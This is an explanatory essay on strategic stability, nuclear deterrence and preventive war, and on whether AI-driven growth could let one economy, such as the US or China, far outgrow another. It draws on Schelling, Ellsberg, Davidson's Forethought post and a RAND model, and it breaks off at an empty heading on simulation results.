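# Rapid economic power shifts between great powers and strategic stability

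## Strategic stability, deterrence and preventive war defined

If one great power's economy pulls far ahead of another's within a decade or two, war between them could become either less or more likely. Once the weaker state has fallen far behind, it may see no point in fighting and give way on disputes that might have led to war. But if it sees itself falling behind, it may decide to fight while it still has a chance. Nuclear weapons complicate both arguments, because a poor state with a few hundred warheads that no enemy can find or destroy can still devastate a rich one.

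The question is much older than artificial intelligence, but AI has made it more pressing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research and so its own improvement, perhaps until it reaches superintelligence, a term Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use in *Superintelligence Strategy* for AI far better than humans at almost any mental task. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, suggests that superintelligence could increase industrial output enough to shift the world distribution of power towards the country that built it.

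### Deterrence and the forces that survive

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) essentially defines deterrence as keeping an enemy from attacking a state or its allies by threatening to retaliate. The threat is effective only if the state can still retaliate after being attacked.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued against the view, held by most Western commentators in the 1950s, that deterrence was automatic because both sides had hydrogen bombs. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. He criticised the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Russian attack would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads on missiles and the Americans had ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had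 assumed the ten bombs would reach Russia. Even if the bombers were spread over ten bases, each in the strongest shelter imaginable, he argued, a given bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack of that size.

Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack, rather than on matching the enemy weapon for weapon. He identified six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, and an attacker need only find the one at which a particular force is weakest. The force must run safely in peacetime at a cost the state can bear. It must survive the attack, and someone must then be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite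 shelters and evacuation.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, turned this into a general account of stability. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguishes a balance in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first, and only the second is stable. By this measure, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

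Counterforce is the targeting of an adversary's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. By the same reasoning, Schelling thought it more dangerous than targeting cities, even though it sounds more humane. A weapon that can destroy missiles in their silos is most useful before those missiles are launched, so it gives its owner a reason to strike first that a weapon able only to kill civilians does not. Schelling therefore welcomed missile submarines on both sides, and suggested that the US Navy should work hard on detecting submarines while hoping that the problem had no solution.

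Large and roughly equal arsenals can be more stable than small ones, because an attacker needs more missiles per target to disarm a rival with a larger arsenal. In Schelling's example, a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one of the state's missiles. An attacker needs about 200 missiles to reduce an arsenal of 200 to that level, about 800 for an arsenal of 400, and about 2,400 for an arsenal of 800, so the required ratio rises from 1:1 to 2:1 to 3:1. Schelling added that budget limits themselves might keep the peace, since neither side could afford enough missiles to disarm the other.

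A large economic gap would weaken that last support, but an attacker could also reduce the number of missiles it needs instead of buying more. Schelling's calculation assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, or cannot see between salvoes which targets it has already hit. If it could see this perfectly, it would need only 1,400 missiles instead of 2,400.

### The incentive to strike first

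Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* how two states that both preferred peace might still end up at war. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Daniel Ellsberg, then another RAND economist, gave the problem a form that is easy to put numbers on. Let peace be worth 100 to a state, and let suffering the first blow in a nuclear war be worth 0. Striking first is worth 20, which is dreadful, but better than waiting for the blow. Now suppose the state puts the chance of an enemy attack at *q*. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 100 on average, and striking first looks better once that figure drops below 20, which happens when *q* passes 80 per cent. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called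 this threshold the critical risk. In general it equals the gap between peace and striking first, divided by the gap between peace and being struck. (The formula treats the payoff from striking first as the same whatever the rival was about to do.)

| Invented case | Peace | Striking first | Being struck | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's forces would survive an attack | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
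| The rival's forces are easy to destroy | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30% |
| The rival's forces would survive, but peace is going badly | 40 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Peace looks worse than striking first | 15 | 20 | 0 | none needed |

In the second case an ambiguous radar signal might be enough to prompt a strike. The rival's weakness makes the state in the table readier to strike, which is why Schelling argued that a country could gain from its enemy's forces being safe. In the third case the weapons are unchanged, but peace has become worth less, so the threshold has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent. Ellsberg suggested that lost prestige, lost allies and setbacks at home might make peace worth less to the Soviet Union. Relative economic decline might have the same effect on a state.

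Schelling's basic model produced no gradual spiral in which each side arms in response to the other's alarm, although he had expected one. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each side a known probability of attacking through madness or accident. If both probabilities are 0.2, they give neither side a reason to attack, because both can see that peace is still the better bet. Once either probability exceeds 0.5, both sides attack at once.

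A spiral does appear when Schelling adds imperfect warning systems to his model. A government that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it launches. That makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, so its rival has more to fear and may demand less evidence too.

### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and the wider sense

Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation has an incentive to strike first. Arms-race stability means that neither side has an incentive to build up quickly for fear of becoming vulnerable. Together they make up strategic stability in its usual narrow sense, in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for an arsenal that would let it do so.

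In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) argues that the two parts are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that doubts whether its forces would survive can launch them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more within years. Acton's best example is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the Americans had studied a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. The resulting worry about vulnerability helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

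People also use the term much more loosely. Acton reports that Edward Warner, a US arms-control official, listed the narrow sense first, then the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and finally peaceful and harmonious relations among states generally. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still uses the narrow sense as its baseline. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) reported an objection from the defence analyst Elbridge Colby that a single-minded effort to prevent nuclear use could make a large conventional war easier to start. He preferred to define a relationship as stable if a state would use nuclear weapons only to defend its vital interests. According to Acton, much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept and doubts that it fits two countries as unequal as China and the United States then were. On that view,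 a large enough gap in power would be unstable by definition.

The narrow sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether nuclear stability brings peace. It may not, since two states that feel safe from nuclear attack can become more willing to fight each other below the nuclear level, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, goes further and questions whether the balance of weapons explains much about war. It argues that Schelling's generation, which had Pearl Harbor and July 1914 in mind, misread both. Japan's attack surprised the Americans tactically, but it followed a long diplomatic confrontation that both governments knew might end in war. Most historians now trace the First World War to deliberate political choices more than to mobilisation timetables. The Cold War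 fits the theory poorly too. The superpowers reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, when the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and détente collapsed in the 1970s, after they signed treaties meant to secure stability.

Acton had already answered a version of this complaint. He wrote that nobody ever claimed vulnerable missiles cause wars by themselves, only that fear of a first strike can push states into war if relations become bad enough for some other reason. That seems a fair defence, but it concedes that the theory doesn't explain those other reasons, such as a great economic shift. The narrow concept covers only how much more dangerous the weapons would make such a shift.

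### Preventive and preemptive war

In the last row of the table, the state attacks because it expects peace to turn out worse than war, even though it has no fear of being attacked. This is the logic of preventive war, which a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemptive war, which a state begins because it believes the other side is about to attack, belongs to the rows above.

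In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by what leaders want. Leaders who preempt do not want a war but think they have no choice, while those who prevent want one now because they expect to face a worse one later. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 was clearly preventive. Russia was finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, and Japan's leaders could see that each year of waiting would leave them weaker. The textbook case of preemption is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though scholars dispute how closely even that decision fits the definition.

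Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive, which can be stronger or weaker, rather than a "preventive war", because wars have several causes and he can think of none for which this motive alone would have been enough. Decline does not always produce a preventive motive. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight, and Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. A declining state would usually do better to strike a bargain, but the commitment problem may stop it, because the rising state cannot bind itself to honour the bargain once it is strong.

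Prevention and preemption are often confused. The strategist Colin Gray wrote a monograph to distinguish them when US officials were defending prevention, which is controversial, as preemption, which is not. Some writing on AI also confuses them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, warns that states may take destabilising actions to "preempt" a rival from launching a feedback loop in AI development. The motive in that scenario is preventive, because no attack is imminent and the states fear what the rival will be able to do later. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "preventive" in Levy's sense when they write of "preventive sabotage" against a rival's bid for AI dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also uses it this way when it asks whether fear of a rival's decisive advantage would lead to preventive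 war.

### What "power" refers to

A state can rise or decline in wealth, in armed force, or in the result it could expect from a war, and these do not always move together. Levy criticizes formal models of war for usually treating power as a single quantity, while the leaders in his cases worried about specific things. In 1914, the Germans feared the army that Russia would have by 1917. In 1941, Japan was short of raw materials and could not keep up with the American economy. In the mid-1930s, France watched the growth of the German army, while Britain watched the German air force.

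Because the expected result of a fight matters most for questions of war and peace, a power shift is best understood as a change in what each of two states could expect to gain by fighting, whatever its source. When both sides have nuclear weapons, these expected gains can change independently of wealth. If one economy doubled while the other stood still, neither government would have better prospects in a nuclear war as long as the poorer state's submarines stayed hidden. A breakthrough in finding submarines, however, could transform those prospects with hardly any economic growth. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so, would therefore take more than a larger national income.

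Mistaken expectations can also do harm. Geist and Lohn point out that a system for tracking and targeting a rival's launchers can be destabilising even if it does not work, as long as the rival believes that it does. They suspect that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works.

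## How large and how fast economic gaps between states have been

Wealth is the easiest part of national power to measure, but economists measure it in several ways, and the choice can determine which of two countries looks stronger. In 2026 the American economy is one and a half times the size of China's by one standard measure and about a quarter smaller by another.

### Measures of national economic power

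Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. To compare two countries, economists must convert both figures into one currency, and the simplest way is to use market exchange rates. GDP at market rates is a fair guide to what a country could buy abroad, such as oil or advanced chips. But it moves with the currency. If the yuan fell by 10 per cent next month, China's GDP would fall by a tenth on this measure even if the country produced just as much as before. Forecasters therefore have to make assumptions about exchange rates. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that most inflation-adjusted exchange rates will stay at their average for August.

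GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in prices. Economists convert at the exchange rate that would make a similar basket of goods and services cost the same in both countries. Haircuts, rents and soldiers' pay are cheaper in China than in America, so China's economy looks bigger at PPP than at market exchange rates. The correction matters most when one country is rich and the other is still developing, according to *Unpacking China's GDP* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and it moves China from second place in the world to first. PPP is the better guide to what a government can get from its own workers and factories, but it overstates the buying power of a country that has to import what it needs at world prices.

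Political scientists often use the Composite Index of National Capabilities instead. It averages a state's share of the world total on six measures: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. The index gives iron and steel production the same weight as military spending and leaves out technology. In the early 1980s it ranked the Soviet Union above the United States, even though the Soviet economy was stagnating.

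The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that GDP and the composite index measure gross resources. They count what a population produces but do not subtract the cost of feeding, policing and protecting it. His rough correction is to multiply GDP by GDP per head. If two countries have equal GDP but one has four times the people, the more populous one scores a quarter as much. There is no theoretical reason to give the two factors equal weight. The case for the measure rests on how well it predicts who wins wars, which a later section covers.

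Britain and China in the nineteenth century show how much the choice matters. The Globalist's *12 Facts on China's Economic History* (2014) puts China's economy in 1820 at six times the size of Britain's, which was then the largest in Europe. That agrees with the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose work is the basis for most long-run comparisons. The table uses his figures, which adjust for purchasing power.

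| Measure | 1820 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | China 6.3 times Britain | China 1.9 times Britain |
| GDP per head | Britain 2.8 times China | Britain 6 times China |
| GDP × GDP per head | China 2.2 times Britain | Britain 3.2 times China |

In 1870 China still had nearly twice Britain's output, but Britain was three times as powerful on Beckley's measure. The composite index for that year falls between the two, since China had more than ten times as many people and Britain made about half the world's iron.

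The exact figures are uncertain. Broadberry, Guan and Li acknowledge in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* that their estimates for China are less certain than those for modern Europe and North America. Maddison worked backwards from 1990 prices, and comparisons based on the prices of the time put north-western Europe further ahead of Asia than his method does. China's sixfold lead in 1820 may therefore be overstated.

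### The arithmetic of relative growth

A country can grow faster than ever before and still decline relative to its rivals. Britain was losing ground to the United States in the two decades after 1851 even though, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, British GDP per head rose by 2.06 per cent a year, the fastest sustained growth in the country's history.

Suppose one economy grows at a rate *g*₁ and another at *g*₂. After *t* years, the ratio of the first to the second is its starting value multiplied by

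((1 + *g*₁) / (1 + *g*₂))^*t*

If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 7 per cent a year while the other grows at 2 per cent, the ratio of the larger to the smaller rises by about 4.9 per cent a year and reaches about 2.6 after 20 years. If the faster-growing economy started at half the size of the other, it would catch up after about 14 and a half years.

If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent, the first will be about 10 times as large as the second after ten years. The first will have grown to nearly 14 times its original size, and the second will have grown by about a third. The gap would be about the same if one economy did not grow for a decade while the other shrank by 21 per cent a year.

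### How fast real shifts went

The next table applies this arithmetic to some of the major shifts since 1870. The figures for Russia and for China are IMF estimates at purchasing power parity, and the rest are from Maddison. The fourth column gives the yearly change in the ratio in favour of the gaining side, and the last column gives the change that would result from ten years at that pace.

| Comparison | Start | End | Shift per year | Shift per decade at that pace |
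|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany as a share of Britain, 1870–1913 | 72% | 106% | 0.9% | 1.1 times |
| Soviet Union as a share of the US, 1928–1937 | 29% | 48% | 5.6% | 1.7 times |
| Japan as a share of the US, 1950–1973 | 11% | 35% | 5.2% | 1.7 times |
| Soviet Union as a share of the US, 1980–1990 | 40% | 34% | 1.7% | 1.2 times |
| Russia as a share of the US, 1992–1998 | 25% | 14% | 10% | 2.6 times |
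| China as a share of the US, 1990–2026 | 17% | 136% | 6% | 1.8 times |

Germany's rise past Britain, the classic case of one great power overtaking another, was very slow. German output grew by about 2.8 per cent a year and British output by 1.9 per cent, so Germany's economy took four decades to go from clearly smaller than Britain's to slightly larger.

The Soviet Union under its first five-year plans moved much faster, but it owed a good part of its gain to the Great Depression. American output in 1937 was only about 5 per cent higher than in 1928. Had it grown by 3 per cent a year instead, the Soviet economy would have reached about 38 per cent of the American one rather than 48. (Official Soviet statistics showed far faster growth than Maddison's, and few Western economists believed them.)

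The Soviet economy's decline relative to America's in the 1980s was smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Maddison estimated Soviet output at 34 per cent of America's in 1990, while another estimate at purchasing power parity was about 45 per cent. A government judging the decline in 1990 could easily have been wrong by more than the whole change since 1980. The steep fall came after the Soviet Union broke up, when Russia's economy shrank while America's grew. This was the fastest shift in the table and the one most clearly caused by the declining state's own collapse.

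Japan's output grew by more than 9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, but US output grew by almost 4 per cent, so Japan's relative gain was about the same as the Soviet Union's in the 1930s.

China's rise is the largest of these shifts. Its output relative to America's grew about eightfold between 1990 and 2026, compared with about threefold for Japan between 1950 and 1973. In China's best decade, from about 2003 to 2013, its economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year while America's grew by a little under 2 per cent, which multiplied the ratio of China's output to America's by about 2.2. China's output overtook America's around the mid-2010s, according to the inflation-adjusted series that Our World in Data charts.

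At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose from about 8 per cent of America's in 1989 to 41 per cent in 2010 and 71 per cent in 2020, then fell to 64 per cent in 2025. China still grew faster in real terms over those last five years, but American prices rose more and the yuan weakened against the dollar. Anyone who relied on market rates would therefore have concluded that China had begun to decline relative to America, even though it was still rising when measured by purchasing power.

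### The United States and China in late 2026

The IMF estimates that American GDP in 2026 is $32.6 trillion and China's is $21.5 trillion at market rates, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. At purchasing power parity, China's GDP is larger, at $44.6 trillion, while the American figure is unchanged. Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, favours the United States on both GDP figures because China has about four times the population. The American lead on that measure is about nine to one at market rates and two to one at purchasing power parity.

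The gap between the United States and China is much wider in AI computing capacity than in economic output. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the US share of the world's AI chip cluster performance at about 75 per cent as of May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. These figures are now a year and a half old.

More recent evidence comes from individual data centres, many of which the research group Epoch AI tracks with satellite images and permits. A November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the Chinese company Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world by that measure. Epoch AI counts capacity in "H100-equivalents", a unit that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses. One unit is the peak speed of a single H100,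 a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, and implies that Colossus 2 holds well over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2's power draw at about 946 megawatts. Horinger therefore has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity but uses 18 per cent as much power, so it gets only about 40 per cent as much computing from each watt.

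Horinger is a little over two years behind the world's largest site. It has about the capacity that the largest site had in August 2024, which Epoch AI put at 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record capacity for a single site has since doubled about every seven months. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but if the record keeps doubling at that pace, Horinger would then have only about 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

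One site does not represent a whole country, but the figures for chip production show the same pattern more starkly. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing output of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

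China's installed capacity is not nearly that far behind, partly because Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips. Export policy can therefore change this gap faster than it could change a gap in GDP. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

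The two countries are much closer in the quality of their AI models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China and a group of countries around the G7 as at parity in AI models. It rates that group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China as leading in energy and dominant in critical raw materials. The parity rating is compatible with a lag of a few months because such a lag makes little difference to most commercial uses, though it could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself quickly. Both assessments rest mainly on released models, and a laboratory may have a better one that it has not released.

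AI has not yet changed the GDP figures much. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is double the earlier share, but still small compared with the swings caused by exchange rates.

### How unusual a tenfold shift would be

For one economy to gain tenfold on another in a decade, the ratio between them must rise by about 26 per cent a year. At China's average pace since 1990, a tenfold gain takes about 40 years. In China's best decade, the gain was 2.2-fold. In 2007, its best single year in that period, China's economy grew by about 14 per cent, less than half the rate in the 30 per cent example.

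War has changed the ratio between two states' economic output faster than peaceful growth has. By Maddison's estimates, German output fell from 43 per cent of America's in 1938 to 11 per cent in 1946, roughly a fourfold shift in eight years. That shift required an American wartime boom and the bombing, defeat and occupation of Germany, and it was still less than half of a tenfold shift.

At least one country, Equatorial Guinea, has come close to a tenfold gain on the United States. After oil companies found large offshore fields there, its economy grew about fifteenfold between 1990 and 1999 on the IMF's figures, or about 9.5-fold relative to the US economy. But it had around half a million people and could sell its oil to a world market thousands of times its size. The United States produces a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, so it could not grow tenfold by selling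 to other countries. Most of the extra demand would have to come from within its own economy.

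## Whether AI could make one economy far outgrow another

An economy the size of America's could grow tenfold in a decade only if something removed the ordinary limits on growth. Labour is among the hardest limits to overcome, because a country can build factories much faster than it can raise and train workers. If AI systems and robots could do the work instead, a country could manufacture its labour force, and the first to do so might far outgrow the others.

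Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. He calls the piece speculative, but he separates his premises clearly and says which ones he doubts.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in size

Davidson starts with ordinary growth. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year, their relative size never changes, so one that is eight times the size of the other will still be eight times the size a century later.

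His next premise is that AGI able to automate physical work as well as office work would make growth accelerate. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend in the same way. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and the rest of this argument fails if they are right.

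To illustrate accelerating growth, he uses a curve on which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country's economy starts 1.5 times as large as another's, and the smaller economy initially grows at 2 per cent a year. The larger one must then initially grow at 3 per cent. It is 2.25 times as large as its rival after 20 years and six times as large after 30. A few years later the formula gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so the curve is useful only until physical limits slow growth.

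The lead may be easier to think of in years. If one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow at 3 per cent, the smaller one will take about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. Suppose both then accelerate along the same path, with the follower always 14 years behind. Once output has doubled every two years for 14 years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. In general, a lead of *L* years gives a ratio of 2^(*L*/*D*), where *D* is the time output takes to double.

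The same formula shows how fast growth would have to be for a short lead to matter. Suppose two economies were seven months apart, as the best American and Chinese AI models have been on average. If output doubled every year, which is roughly Davidson's estimate for physical capital soon after AGI, the leader would be only 50 per cent larger than the follower. For the leader to be ten times as large, output would have to double about every two months. Davidson thinks technology might eventually allow doubling times of weeks.

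### Trade, copying and deliberate effort

So far the argument has left out trade. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, and a bigger bloc grows faster than a smaller one. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then stop trading without falling behind, and it could use the threat of doing so to insist on terms that preserved its lead.

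Davidson cites Britain as a precedent for a country passing half of world output on its own. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 72 per cent of the total. The same increase would take China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of the total. The precedent is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries, and by the end it still produced less than a tenth of the world's output.

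A bloc of countries might exceed half of world output sooner than a single country would. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, but the total falls well short of half at purchasing power parity.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leading country that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterward, and if its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in under two years. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

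Davidson is much less sure that a leader could stop others from copying it. Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century through diffusion, the spread of a technology from the state that has it first to others. AI has also been easy to copy. The American company OpenAI published a graph of performance against computing time when it announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and they can take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

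Private companies would speed the spread of technology to other countries. When an American company sells a new technology abroad, both it and the buyer gain, but people in the buyer's country also learn something about how to make the technology. The sale raises American output but lowers America's future share of world output. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would therefore have to ban many sales that would make the country richer.

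Another reason to expect diffusion is that thinking, which AI supplies, is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build the first generation of advanced robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

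Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would make one. He can imagine a small group doing so after seizing power with the help of obedient AI. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Its members might hesitate, since 51 per cent of them could later do the same to the other 49 per cent, but a shared ideology might hold the bloc together.

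His second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle raise its output about a billionfold. This would not necessarily change any country's share, because one with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. But claiming these resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Growth must slow once technology reaches its limits, and followers would then catch up unless the leader had already used its lead to claim most of the available energy.

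### Whether copying could keep pace

In the published discussion of the post, one critic argued that Davidson had overestimated diffusion, because people take months or years to dissect a foreign product and learn to make it. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed while a rival's engineers still worked at human speed, whatever they copied would be obsolete by the time they could make it. The critic added that leaks would also stop, because AI systems would replace the human researchers who now change jobs, talk or spy.

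Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. He argued that if AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues. He agreed that spying would become harder but thought that companies reveal more by selling and publishing than they lose to spies.

The two then realized that the critic had assumed the leader alone would have superhuman AI for some months, while Davidson had assumed that others could buy it or build something close. Davidson accepted that during a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying might then be too slow. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, after which a follower would have equally good AI. If the leader still needed years to build its factories and robots,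 the follower could catch up. The critic expected the software and industrial booms to overlap, so the follower would not have that time.

Davidson and the critic also disagreed about how much existing companies could demand. Davidson argued that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The critic thought that a superhuman AI would get around a refusal, perhaps by hiring away ASML's staff or buying from its suppliers. The critic also compared the factories that American AI might build abroad to the mines and railways that European colonisers built, which did little to make the colonies equal partners. Davidson replied that Germany, unlike a colony, could tax what the factories on its soil produced.

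Another critic questioned whether economic size would bring control at all. The American economy is already about 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons.

### The RAND model

Davidson does not settle how strong diffusion would have to be to stop a lead from growing. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) addresses this question in *Decisive Economic Advantage* with a model of two economies, a leader and a follower. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a condition in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. This does not imply that the leader can force the follower to do anything.

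In the model, four gaps between the two economies determine the gap in income per head (Δy). The technology gap (Δx) is the difference in how good their technology is, and the deployment gap (Δz) is the difference in how widely they use AI. The hardware gap (Δh) covers chips, data centres and energy, and the capital gap (Δκ) covers other machines and buildings. Each gap, including the income gap, is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

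Four equations link them. A prime marks the rate of change per year:

Δx′ = λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = μ Δy + λh Δh

Δy = 0.3 Δκ + 0.7 (Δx + Δz)

In the first equation, the technology gap can shrink or grow by itself, and what the leader learns from using AI more widely adds to it. In the second, better technology encourages deployment, but a shortage of hardware limits it. The third converts extra income into extra hardware. The last calculates income from the gaps, using Δh instead of Δz when hardware is scarce. For the first 3 to 24 months, the leader also gets an outside boost to technology, deployment and hardware, which then fades.

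| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Self-feedback of the technology gap: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI helps to build better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much wide use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How quickly the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
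| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How quickly the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |

A λ of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else acted on it.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is plentiful or scarce and whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly. The simplest has plentiful hardware and fast capital. If λx and λz are both negative, each gap would close by itself, but the two can still keep each other open. They diverge when

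βρ > λx λz

The left side measures how strongly deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment. The right side measures how strongly the gaps tend to close. If both λs are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. The gaps then widen if each feedback is 0.3, which makes the left side 0.09, and close if each is 0.1, which makes it 0.01.

If the leader starts 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, its income is initially 1.21 times the follower's. With feedbacks of 0.3, each log gap grows by a net 10 per cent a year, and after 20 years the leader's income is about 4.1 times the follower's. With feedbacks of 0.1, the ratio falls to 1.03 over the same period. Neither example involves an intelligence explosion. Sytsma calls the feedback loop that widens the gap a development flywheel.

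If hardware is plentiful but capital adjusts slowly, the condition for divergence is the same, but the income gap opens more slowly because the leader takes longer to build the machines and buildings needed to make full use of its better technology.

When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, a different loop operates, in which extra income buys hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology. The economies diverge when βμ > λx(λh + μ). With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β must exceed 0.6. If μ doubles to 0.1, β need only exceed 0.2. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader if it reinvests heavily enough. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts slowly, the same loop operates with delays, and the condition is too complicated to reduce to one inequality.

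### What the simulations found

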